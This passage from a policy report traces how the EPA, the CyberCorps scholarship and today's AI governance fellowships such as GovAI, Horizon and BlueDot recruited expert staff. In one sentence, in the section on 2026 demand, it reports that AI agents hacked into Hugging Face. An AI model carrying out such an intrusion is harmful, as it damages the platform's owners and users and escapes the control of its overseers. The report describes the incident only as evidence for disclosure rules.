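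Environmental groups hired most of their lobbying staff after the first big laws had passed. These laws imposed billions of dollars in costs on industry, and the groups needed people to defend them when Congress considered changes. Members' contributions paid for much of this work. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985, according to Muehlhauser. Even so, lobbying employed very few people. In 1975 the EPA had about 260 times as many employees as the leading groups had lobbying staff.

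### An agency made from other agencies

Before 1970, several departments shared responsibility for controlling pollution. A presidential advisory council led by the businessman Roy Ash recommended moving most of this work to a single independent agency. The council worried that a department with another mission might set biased standards. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, promoted farming and also decided which pesticides farmers could use. Nixon sent Congress a reorganisation plan in July 1970. Neither chamber voted it down, so it took effect that December.

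The new agency got its first experts from fifteen existing units that moved into it, according to the EPA's own history. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare gave up its staff for air pollution, solid waste, drinking water and radiological health. The Interior Department contributed its water quality agency, and the Agriculture Department contributed its pesticide registration office. Specialists in radiation standards came from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Radiation Council. The first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, therefore started with people who already knew the science and the existing rules. He was a lawyer who had prosecuted river polluters in Indiana.

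*The Guardian*, an official history of the EPA's early years, puts the agency's first workforce at more than 5,000 (Williams, 1993). The staff did not all fit in one building, and Alan Eckert, who came from the old water agency, remembered that Ruckelshaus had to rent a movie theatre for his first meeting with all of them.

Ruckelshaus could act quickly because the agency started with experienced staff and did not have to recruit and train everyone from scratch. In his second week he announced formal notices giving Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. In its first year the agency referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department.

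But the staff also brought old habits and quarrels. They were used to four different sets of policies and procedures, which took several years to sort out. Williams says that staff in Agriculture's pesticide programme had often tried to thwart their counterparts at Health, Education, and Welfare, and both groups now had to work for the same administrator.

Ruckelshaus's advisers also wanted to change how the staff divided up their work. The inherited offices each dealt with one medium, such as air or water, and an air specialist could solve a smokestack problem by sending the waste into a river. Alain Enthoven, an analyst from the Defense Department, suggested organising the agency by function instead, with divisions for research, standards and enforcement. Ruckelshaus planned to reorganise the agency in three stages, but he never carried out the last one, which would have abolished the separate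 offices, because he had no time and the pollution laws dealt with air and water separately. The EPA still has separate offices for air and water in 2026.

### How the EPA grew and shrank

The EPA publishes annual workforce figures in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one. The series begins with 4,084 in fiscal year 1970, which ended before the agency opened, so that figure presumably covers staff in the units it inherited.

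| Fiscal year | EPA workforce (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 5,744 |
| 1975 | 10,438 |
| 1980 | 13,078 |
| 1983 | 10,832 |
| 1990 | 16,318 |
| 1999 | 18,110 |
| 2016 | 14,779 |
| 2025 | 14,130 (ceiling) |
| 2026 | 12,312 (ceiling) |

New laws drove much of the early growth in the agency's workforce, which nearly doubled between 1971 and 1975. Under President Reagan it fell by 17% from its 1980 level, but it had passed that level again by 1987. The 2026 ceiling is lower than the workforce in any year since 1984, though comparisons with years before 2017 are rough because the figures up to 2016 count the work that staff actually did, while later ones are limits that the agency set for itself.

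The actual number of employees fell more steeply. The Congressional Research Service reports a 23% drop during 2025, from 16,155 to 12,448. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* gives a lower figure of 12,198 for September 2025, from a staffing plan the agency sent to the White House budget office. Administrator Lee Zeldin had said he wanted staffing near Reagan-era levels. E&E News' *Zeldin wants a Reagan-era sized EPA. He already has one* pointed out that this target was vague, because the workforce ranged from about 10,800 to 14,400 under Reagan.

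### When one employer has the scientists

The EPA's Office of Research and Development once employed more than 1,100 scientists, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office*, and over 325 of its staff had already left when the agency confirmed in July 2025 that it would close the office. The agency formally notified Congress of the closure in February 2026. By then only about 100 employees remained, and they reportedly moved to the air, water and land offices.

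Other governments had relied on these scientists too. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) notes that the office gave technical help to states and tribes and ran a programme assessing the health effects of chemicals, whose work other federal and state regulators also used. The Environmental Council of the States, an association of state environmental officials, told Congress that states "are not resourced or equipped to perform such work". Testing a chemical in one national laboratory is cheaper than testing it in 50 states, but it leaves the states with few alternatives if the laboratory closes.

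The EPA presented the change as a better use of its scientists. It said it would add hundreds of technical experts to the offices that write rules for air, water and chemicals, where thousands of scientists and engineers already worked (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Researchers may well produce more useful work when they sit closer to the people writing rules. Some of those who left have probably taken their knowledge to universities, states or companies, so the country has lost less expertise than the agency has. But the Congressional Research Service found little public information on how the other offices were carrying out the old research work, so the EPA's claim is hard to check.

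The agency also created an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which reports to the administrator. An official has since said that the administration's priorities influence the agency's research (Graham 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). After close to 150 employees signed a public letter of dissent, the EPA put them on leave and investigated them. It later fired some and moved to suspend many others (Bogardus 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*). These penalties give scientists a strong reason to keep quiet if they have few other places to do the same work.

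Congress sets the EPA's budget but generally leaves the number of staff to the agency. The latest spending law requires the EPA to maintain enough staff to fulfil its mission and legal duties, but doesn't specify a number. The agency has said it will follow the law, and it has proposed a staffing ceiling of 12,500 for 2027, which would restore fewer than 200 positions.

A change of president affects the environmental lawyers less, because they work for many separate groups with their own donors. But these groups could not take over the EPA's research. By the early 2000s NRDC had a million members, more than 200 staff and a budget of about $55 million a year, less than 1% of the EPA's budget.

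## How did governments recruit for cybersecurity?

Governments needed two kinds of cybersecurity worker. Operators defend computer systems by watching networks, fixing weak points and dealing with break-ins. Policy specialists write the laws, standards and contract terms that set how well everyone else must defend their systems. The US government created scholarships, apprenticeships and special hiring rules for operators. It did far less for policy specialists, most of whom came from other careers, as the first bioethicists had.

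### Operators and policy specialists

Many early operators were system administrators, who kept an organisation's computers running and were often the first to notice an intruder. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer working in the computer centre of a laboratory in Berkeley, California, looked into a 75-cent accounting error and traced it to a hacker who was selling information to Soviet intelligence. The armed forces and intelligence agencies trained other operators. Career switchers took retraining courses and could show professional certificates to employers such as the Defense Department, which required them for many security jobs.

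Policy specialists came more often from law, Congress and the senior ranks of the military. For example, after California began requiring companies in 2003 to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, companies wanted lawyers to explain what they had to disclose. Nick Leiserson, an expert interviewed for CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, was a congressional aide before he joined a think tank. Mark Montgomery, interviewed for the same article, is a retired rear admiral who worked on the law that formalised the government's main cybersecurity scholarship. Private funders, notably the Hewlett Foundation through its Cyber Initiative, filled some of the gap in policy training, and security vendors paid for some policy research.

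Agencies probably did more to recruit operators because they could see they had too few. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the security of federal information systems on its high-risk list in 1997. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) lists a shortage of staff with the technical expertise to manage security controls as one reason. A shortage of policy specialists is harder to notice because a badly drafted rule may cause no obvious trouble for years.

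Recruitment still favours operators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence, lost many of its staff in 2025. By September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Its acting director was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff.

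### The CyberCorps bargain

The best-documented recruitment scheme is the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service. It pays a student's tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, the student agrees to do an internship and then work in an approved government cybersecurity job for as long as the scholarship lasted. The student must start that job within 18 months of graduation. Otherwise, the scholarship becomes a loan, with interest from the date of the award, unless the government grants an extension or a waiver.

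The scheme grew out of a 1998 presidential directive and a 2000 national security plan. The first 31 students enrolled in autumn 2001, and Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2014. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives the money to universities, which choose the students. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, approves their jobs and keeps track of them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, advises on training and helps with job fairs.

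The rules heavily favour the federal government. Under the targets in NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), at least 70% of recipients should go to federal executive agencies, no more than 20% should go to other public employers, such as state governments and federally funded research centres, and up to 10% may teach at participating universities. Jobs with ordinary government contractors do not count, even though contractors do much of the government's security work.

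CyberCorps students must commit to working for the government. Agencies may hire the graduates without the usual competition, but no law requires them to. This hardly mattered for more than 20 years, and Leiserson told CyberScoop that finding a job "wasn't really a concern".

By the time of the 2022 audit, CyberCorps had awarded about $621 million to more than 4,700 people, an average of roughly $132,000 each. By October 2025 it had enrolled 6,146 students, of whom 5,341 had graduated. Computer science was the most common subject. About 55% of recent graduates earned master's degrees and about 40% earned bachelor's.

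### The case for the scheme

NSF puts the placement rate at 95.3% for all graduates up to October 2025. Of the 2,979 who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, 55% did so within three months of graduating and 82% within six. The timing figures leave out anyone who never found an approved job, but the overall placement rate suggests there were few such graduates before the hiring freeze of 2025.

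The graduates went mainly to employers that needed operators. The National Security Agency employed 846 of them, about one in six, and the Navy, Air Force and Army together employed 933. CISA employed 135. Seventy went to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, home of the emergency response team that the Defense Department funded after the Morris worm. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, employed 57 and was the only dedicated regulator among the 15 largest employers. We can't tell what graduates do from where they work, and a few at the National Security Agency may well write policy. Still, a scheme designed to supply rule-writers would probably have sent more people to regulators.

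In an evaluation that OPM finished in 2025, 72% of supervisors said CyberCorps graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs, and 70% said the same of interns. OPM helps to run the scheme, so it was partly assessing its own work. Universities also choose the students competitively, so it's hard to separate the effect of the training from that of picking strong students.

A high placement rate doesn't show how many participants would have joined the government anyway. Some who spoke to CyberScoop had always wanted to. Others had never considered it and signed up to pay for their degrees. They are better evidence that CyberCorps brought in people agencies would otherwise have missed. The internships also helped by giving agencies time before graduation to try students out and process their security clearances, which can otherwise delay a new employee's start.

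Some CyberCorps graduates rose to senior government posts. Mischel Kwon, who finished a master's degree through the programme in 2005, built the Justice Department's first centre for monitoring attacks on its networks and later ran the national computer emergency readiness team. She then left for the security company RSA.

The main complaint about CyberCorps before 2025 was that it was too small, averaging a little over 200 graduates a year. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told CyberScoop that the program was probably working, though not at the scale of the problem. CyberScoop cites an estimate of 500,000 open cybersecurity jobs in the United States, but many of those are at private companies, which CyberCorps was never meant to staff.

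### How long did the graduates stay?

A scheme that costs $132,000 a person is much better value if people stay in government for 15 years than if they leave after two. NSF has to report how long graduates remain in their first jobs, but it has never had good figures. GAO found in 2022 that OPM relied on surveys that only 32% to 50% of recipients answered, too few for reliable results. People who have left government may be less willing to respond, so the results may overstate retention.

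GAO checked NSF and OPM against 19 legal requirements and found that they fully met 13 and partly met the other six. For example, the law requires recipients to prove every year that they are still in a qualifying job, but OPM collected proof only at the start and end of their service. NSF also had no strategy for managing risks to the programme, so GAO's auditors interviewed officials and universities and compiled their own list of 14 risks and challenges, including poor tracking of graduates after their service.

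Both agencies accepted the recommendations. OPM now checks employment every year during the service period, and NSF says it has made risk management part of its routine. The retention data have improved less. In May 2025, OPM finished updating its student database to record how long people stay, but this was too late for the next report to Congress, so NSF relied on surveys again.

In one of these surveys, more than three-quarters of respondents had spent less than three years in their first position. This is very weak evidence about whether CyberCorps built lasting expertise in government. The survey covered only people who had completed their service within the past year, so few of them could have stayed much longer. It also counted a promotion to a different post at the same agency as leaving.

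### What the campus directors wanted

CSET, a technology policy think tank at Georgetown University, interviewed the professors who run CyberCorps on their campuses. The professors asked NSF to consider measures of success other than placing every graduate in the federal government. They were frustrated by long waits for security clearances and other uncertainties in federal hiring, which universities can't control. They also wanted more agency hiring officials to know about the program.

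The directors had a good argument. A placement rate counts a graduate who leaves after two years the same as one who stays for twenty. It could also lead a university to choose students who will easily get a clearance over more talented ones who have, for example, relatives abroad. But some directors also had their own interests in mind. They complained that NSF gave research too much weight in awarding grants, which put colleges that mainly teach at a disadvantage.

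Federal placement should remain one measure of CyberCorps's success, because taxpayers fund the program to staff the government. CSET assumed this was the main goal when it made its recommendations. It was cautious, for example, about the directors' request for more doctoral students, because people with doctorates make up less than 2% of the federal cyber workforce and nobody had established how many more the agencies needed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the placement rate and also measure how long graduates stay, if NSF can collect the data.

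### Moving and counting existing staff

The government has also tried to make better use of the operators it already employs. A 2022 law created a rotation program that lets federal cybersecurity employees work temporarily at another agency, so they can learn how it defends its systems and bring that knowledge back. Only eight employees completed a rotation. An agency that is short of operators has little reason to lend one out, and employees may worry about missing a promotion at their own agency while they are away.

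The gap these schemes were meant to fill is hard to measure. A federal audit in 2025 found that agencies lacked complete and reliable data on the size and cost of their cyber workforce, particularly for contractors. Without such data, Congress can't easily tell whether 200 CyberCorps graduates a year meet a useful share of the government's need.

### The jobs disappear

In January 2025, shortly before President Trump took office, 946 students attended the annual CyberCorps job fair in Washington, 111 more than the year before. Agencies sent 338 representatives, down from 426. Students' job prospects may therefore have been worsening already, but a much more serious setback came when the new administration froze federal hiring and began to cut the workforce.

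From February, CyberCorps students received notices cancelling job offers at NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Some also lost the mentors who might have hired them, because those managers had been dismissed or had taken incentives to leave. In August, organisers told universities that the job fair for the following January had been cancelled. A virtual fair in September included agencies with no vacancies, and another promised for October never took place.

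The 18-month deadline still applied. One student at Indiana University, who already owed more than $100,000 for an undergraduate degree, expected to owe another $150,000. A student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology had given up a ten-year corporate career to join the scheme. In July, OPM advised students to "get creative" and look at state and local governments, but they found few openings there either. OPM also reminded them that they could take a contractor's job to support themselves, but that it wouldn't count towards their service.

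More than 200 students organised and suggested that the government waive repayment for people who couldn't find a job, guarantee a job with each scholarship, or close the scheme. The administration proposed cutting the scheme's funding by 65%, and the programme stopped enrolling new students that autumn. In summer 2025, 27 universities gave paid research work to a total of 76 of their own scholars who still needed an internship.

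The Defense Department runs a similar scholarship, the Cyber Service Academy, and the freeze also affected its graduates. Senator Gillibrand's office, which said the department budgeted more than $100,000 a year for each scholarship, warned that the graduates would go to private companies. Meanwhile, members of Congress were proposing a bill to extend the model to community colleges, paying for degrees and certificates in return for two years of government service. TechTarget's *Cybersecurity workforce bill faces Trump's cuts, freezes* describes a hearing on the bill at which the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, complained that the freeze was keeping cyber talent out.

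### What changed in 2026?

OPM first promised relief in November 2025, after the students had gone to the press. It said it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once that autumn's government shutdown ended, and that it had not yet sent anyone to repayment (Nextgov/FCW, *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students*, 2025). It did not say how long the extension would be. One student told CyberScoop that the gesture seemed "performative" until it was in writing (*OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*). Five months later, CyberScoop still described the deferment as a plan.

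CISA then offered about 100 internships for the summer of 2026, but it withdrew them in April because Congress had not funded its parent department for two months. In an email quoted in Government Executive's *CyberCorps summer internships canceled by cybersecurity agency amid DHS funding lapse* (2026), a CISA official apologised for the "run-around" students had faced two years in a row. Funding returned at the end of the month, but CISA did not tell reporters whether it would restore the places.

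OPM was more optimistic. In April an official told CyberScoop (*CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*) that the agency expected to place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. On 2 June OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a list of candidates they could hire immediately. His *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) put the CyberCorps pool at 549 people, more than two years' worth of graduates at the scheme's average rate. Some of them had probably just graduated, so the number doesn't show how many people from 2025 were still waiting.

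OPM and NSF also gave students some flexibility by suspending the 70% federal placement target, which they acknowledged was unrealistic for the time being, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026). That should make it easier for graduates to take state and local jobs, if they can find them. Confusingly, OPM told reporters for CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* that placement requirements had not changed. Congress kept funding the program despite the proposed cuts, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop that June.

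The email that relaxed the target also changed what new students have to learn. Universities must now explain how each new scholar will become competent in both cybersecurity and AI. The agencies justified this by warning that students without a strong AI background "will not be employable" when they graduate. Existing students were dismayed to be described as part of a "legacy" programme. One said that almost all of their universities had been discouraging the use of AI.

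The scheme, now called CyberAICorps, still favours operators. In 2022 Congress asked NSF to study a separate AI scholarship, which would also have promoted understanding of the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. NSF instead added AI to the existing scheme, where it covers the use of AI in cyber defence and the security of AI systems. This change does little for people who want to write rules for AI companies.

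Elsewhere, federal recruitment was recovering, though unevenly. The Pentagon closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early after more than 15,000 people applied, which suggests that there were more people who wanted entry-level jobs than jobs available (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). In August, OPM set a goal that at least a third of agencies' hires from outside government should be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). OPM's new scheme, Tech Force, had brought in 500 engineers by November, about half its initial goal (FedScoop 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). The Tech Force vacancies on Kupor's June list were at a senior grade, so they offered little to a new CyberCorps graduate.

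### One permitted employer

The service rule makes CyberCorps worth funding. Without it, many graduates would take higher salaries at banks or software companies, and the government would have paid to train private companies' staff. But the same rule leaves graduates without qualifying jobs when the federal government stops hiring. State and local jobs, which were supposed to give graduates a wider choice of employers, became scarce at the same time as federal ones, partly because federal cuts had reduced their funding. Environmental lawyers faced less of this risk because they could work for many separate employers.

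CyberCorps also put most of the risk on students, who were the least able to bear it. A student can't predict or influence a hiring freeze two years ahead. The agencies incurred no penalty for cancelling the offers, which left students facing six-figure debts.

Waiving repayment for graduates who have looked hard for a qualifying job and found none seems the most practical of the students' proposals. It would keep the service rule in normal years and make the government bear the cost of its own hiring freezes. Officials would have to check that graduates had looked, since some would prefer a private-sector salary and no debt. A guaranteed job would be better for students, but agencies would have to reserve posts two or three years ahead, and Congress usually funds them one year at a time. The government could also let contractor jobs count as service during a freeze, so that graduates would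 at least still be protecting its systems.

None of these changes would quickly repair the scheme's reputation. According to Route Fifty, a former White House official warned that professors may become reluctant to recommend students for CyberCorps if earlier nominees struggle to find jobs. The Indiana student still believed in protecting critical infrastructure but never wanted to work for the government again.

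## How do people enter AI governance today?

The US government has no scholarship like CyberCorps for people who want to write rules for AI companies. Non-profits have filled much of the gap, mostly with donors' money, by offering free courses, research fellowships and paid placements in government offices. Other people go straight to a job at an AI company, a government institute or a compliance department.

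The programmes and the competition for places have both grown quickly. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the think tank took 81 people into its three-month fellowships in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and received about 18,000 applications.

### Why demand rose in 2026

Much of the new demand came from worries about misuse of the latest AI models. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open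 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

A government that examines AI models before release needs people who can test them for dangerous abilities and others who can decide how to respond to the results. In July the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in Washington, advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for both groups. In the call, reproduced in Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, Horizon blamed a shortage of expert government staff for slowing the federal response. Horizon exists to supply such staff, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but it also offered at least $170,000 a year to fellows and $250,000 to senior fellows.

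It is unclear how many lasting jobs the new system will create. Pollution laws gave environmental officials steady work because companies needed permits year after year, but an administration can drop a voluntary framework as soon as it loses interest. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people work on it.

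AI companies face firmer obligations under new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI expected much of its risk management work in 2026 to deal with how companies can comply with them. Such laws create work for the company staff who write safety policies and for the officials who read those policies.

Congress has been considering similar rules. In June Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, 2026), no other bill would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack.

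### Free courses

The easiest way to start is to take a free online course. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had taught more than 10,000 in total by 2026. These numbers include people who studied biosecurity or technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

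BlueDot's Frontier AI Governance course takes 25 hours and covers the main policies, the tools available to regulators and possible institutional reforms. BlueDot designed it for engineers considering governance work, people starting policy careers, and policy professionals who need to learn about AI. BlueDot also gives grants to people who want to change careers. The closest precedent is the retraining that brought career switchers into cybersecurity, although they could also earn certificates that employers recognised.

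BlueDot names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers, but this doesn't show how many of the 10,000 found work in the field. Many probably never looked for it. A free course can also be useful to a civil servant or journalist who stays in the same job.

Some introductory programmes are held in person and are much smaller. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) describes a three-day event in Washington that 42 people attended in 2025. Nearly 90% said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards, and some now work at or with the White House science office or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models. People who attend a three-day policy workshop are presumably keen already, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the event changed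 many careers.

### Research fellowships

Most research fellowships last about three months and pay people to complete a project under an experienced supervisor. GovAI's fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they choose a topic. They then write a report, article or opinion piece while attending seminars and meeting people who might later hire them.

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes a three-stage selection process. The first stage is a written application, followed for some applicants by a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The second is a paid work test, and the third is an interview with reference checks. GovAI has no strict degree requirement and accepts both undergraduates and experienced professionals. Fellows in Washington receive $21,000 for three months.

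The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, planned to take up to 45 people for its fellowship in spring 2027, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000. They spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks working with a mentor, which many can do remotely. One earlier fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had been a senior civilian official in the US Army, so these programmes don't only attract recent graduates.

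British programmes tend to be a little shorter. ERA offers £10,000 for ten weeks of research in Cambridge (*About the Fellowship*). In London, Pivotal pays £6,000 or £8,000 for nine weeks and takes about 25 people at a time, from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals.

Research fellowships don't suit everyone the field needs. GovAI reports growing demand for operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers. In 2026 it introduced an applied track for people with experience of such work in other fields. IAPS also has an applied track, and its fellows have run policy workshops and helped evaluate grant applications.

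About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. The figure is useful because GovAI also reports what happened to the others, but it doesn't show how many alumni would have found such a job without the fellowship. Selection is competitive, so the people chosen probably had other good options.

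GovAI also offers one-year research scholar positions to more established researchers, and had 15 research scholars in 2025. Some spent part of their time working for the UK's technology ministry or the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Hastings Center's visiting scholars programme is the closest precedent for these research fellowships, because it also let people from other disciplines try a new field.

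### How Horizon places people in government

Unlike the research fellowships, Horizon places people in the offices that make policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, but they should know a good deal about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, and they can be self-taught. Fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers.

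From January to March, the chosen fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The training is part-time and remote, so they can keep their jobs, and it ends with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host office. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but the fellows decide where to apply and the offices decide whom to take. Most fellows get more than one offer.

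During the placement, Horizon pays the salary and the host office directs the work. The base salary for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a category Horizon has just added. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. Fellows and senior fellows spend a year at a think tank, federal agency or congressional office, and may get a second term. Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

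A congressional office can therefore get a full-time technology expert without using its own budget. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* says a 1970 law makes this possible by letting non-profits pay people who work in government. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Critics object to the donors who fund these salaries, while Horizon says it has no policy goals for the fellowship and does not screen applicants for ideology.

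CyberCorps is the closest precedent for the Horizon fellowship, but Horizon's fellows can choose from a wider range of employers. If federal agencies stop hiring, a fellow can still go to Congress or a think tank.

### How many fellows has Horizon placed?

Horizon's totals vary because they come from different dates and don't always count the same thing. An undated Founders Pledge profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives more than 50 placements. Horizon's summer 2025 call for applications, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, mentions more than 85 fellows and alumni. Its January 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows to train and place during the year, the largest cohort so far.

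The latest count for Horizon, from July 2026, is more than 100 fellows and alumni. This fits the January figures if most of the 35 found a host. TechCongress, an older programme, has placed more people overall, but Horizon's 2026 cohort was more than twice as large.

Horizon says in its July call that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship. That is much higher than GovAI's 60%, but the figures are hard to compare because Horizon's fellows have already spent months in a policy office and GovAI counts only AI governance jobs. Horizon also combines government with other policy work, so a former fellow at a think tank counts the same as one at the State Department. Separate figures for government jobs, and for how long people stay in them, would make it easier to judge whether the fellowship eases the shortage of expertise in government.

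In the January advert, Horizon named its own staff capacity as the biggest obstacle to expansion, so it evidently expected to have enough good applicants and willing hosts. It has also started a cheaper programme, the Career Accelerator, which gives nine months of remote mentoring and career advice to people who can't move to Washington straight away. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 to career grants for them. It planned to expand to at least 100 participants a year, with individual grants of up to $100,000.

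### Few AI specialists in Congress

TechCongress concentrates on Capitol Hill, where it has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015. Its early-career fellows receive the equivalent of $78,000 a year, the same as Horizon's junior fellows. It hoped to place up to 20 people in January 2026, split equally between the parties, but placed 15. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democratic members or committee staff, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee.

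Nine of the 15 fellows had AI among their listed topics, but nobody worked on AI alone. The fellow in Senator Brian Schatz's office, for example, also covered online safety, data privacy and the modernisation of the Senate. This is normal in Congress, where one staffer often handles several unrelated subjects.

As of October 2026, apparently no member of the House had a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Irwin reports that Moran was about to hire the first, on a fellowship for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that members' own staff interpret. The majority party hires most committee staff, so the few AI experts in Congress can lose their jobs when control of a chamber changes.

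Other programmes teach people who already work in government. Georgetown's McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* is for serving congressional staff from both parties. GovAI runs a part-time course for congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers, and plans to keep its dinners at or below $20 a head so that officials can accept them more easily. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a 2025 fellowship in Britain in which 20 civil servants took part. These programmes most resemble Henry Manne's economics seminars for judges, which also taught people who already had the power to use what they learned.

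Training existing staff avoids having to find new posts. But a staffer who covers five other subjects has little time to follow AI closely, and may move to an unrelated job a year later.

### Going straight to a job

AI companies employ policy staff to write safety policies, deal with regulators and argue for rules the company prefers. These teams fill vacancies individually rather than in annual cohorts, which makes them harder to measure than the fellowships. Some recruits come from the same programmes as government staff. GovAI's 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the industry group Frontier Model Forum, and one GovAI research scholar went to Microsoft. The closest precedent is the lawyers companies hired after 2003 to explain California's data breach law. People who move between these teams and government may bring the industry's outlook with them.

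Government AI institutes hire technical researchers to test advanced models, and policy staff to advise ministers or agencies. The UK AI Security Institute submitted projects for GovAI fellows, as GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* explains, and its researchers mentor Pivotal's fellows, so it can see how people work before they apply for a job. The closest precedent is the EPA, but it inherited thousands of people who already worked on pollution, while the AI institutes had no comparable workforce to inherit.

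Tech Force, a federal scheme, recruits engineers for terms of one to two years (Euronews, 2025). Its main task is to modernise the government's own technology, so it probably does more to help agencies use AI than to help them regulate it.

A professional certificate suits people whose employer has added AI to their existing job. The IAPP, a privacy association, offers one called the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. A privacy lawyer or auditor can study for it in the evenings instead of taking three months off for a fellowship. Its closest precedent is the cybersecurity certificate, which became more valuable after the Defense Department required it for particular jobs.

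### Programmes with other aims

GovAI, IAPS and BlueDot focus on the effects of very advanced AI, including possible catastrophe. Many people in AI governance work on other problems, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance or the market power of large technology companies. Even the TechCongress cohort includes people who work on consumer protection, privacy and antitrust.

In Europe, much of this work takes place in civil society groups. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* says more than half of the groups the fund supports are social and environmental justice organisations. The fund wants the people most affected by AI to help decide how it develops. It brings new people into AI governance partly by funding groups that already campaign on other issues, so a lawyer at a workers' rights organisation, for example, can begin to specialise in AI without changing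 jobs or moving to a capital city.

The European AI & Society Fund also tries to keep people in the field, and was worried that activists were burning out. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* mentions a type of grant that 29 groups requested, and about one in five of these grants related to staff wellbeing. None of the American fellowships' published results address burnout, perhaps because most of their alumni have only recently started work.

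The Ford Foundation's support for environmental law groups is the closest precedent, because it also funded independent organisations to put pressure on government and industry. But the European fund is modest by the standards of AI governance. Eighteen partners have pledged €10 million to it, while BlueDot alone has raised several times as much. A newcomer looking for a free course or a paid fellowship is therefore probably more likely to find one about advanced AI than about workers' rights.

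### Thousands of applicants, few senior people

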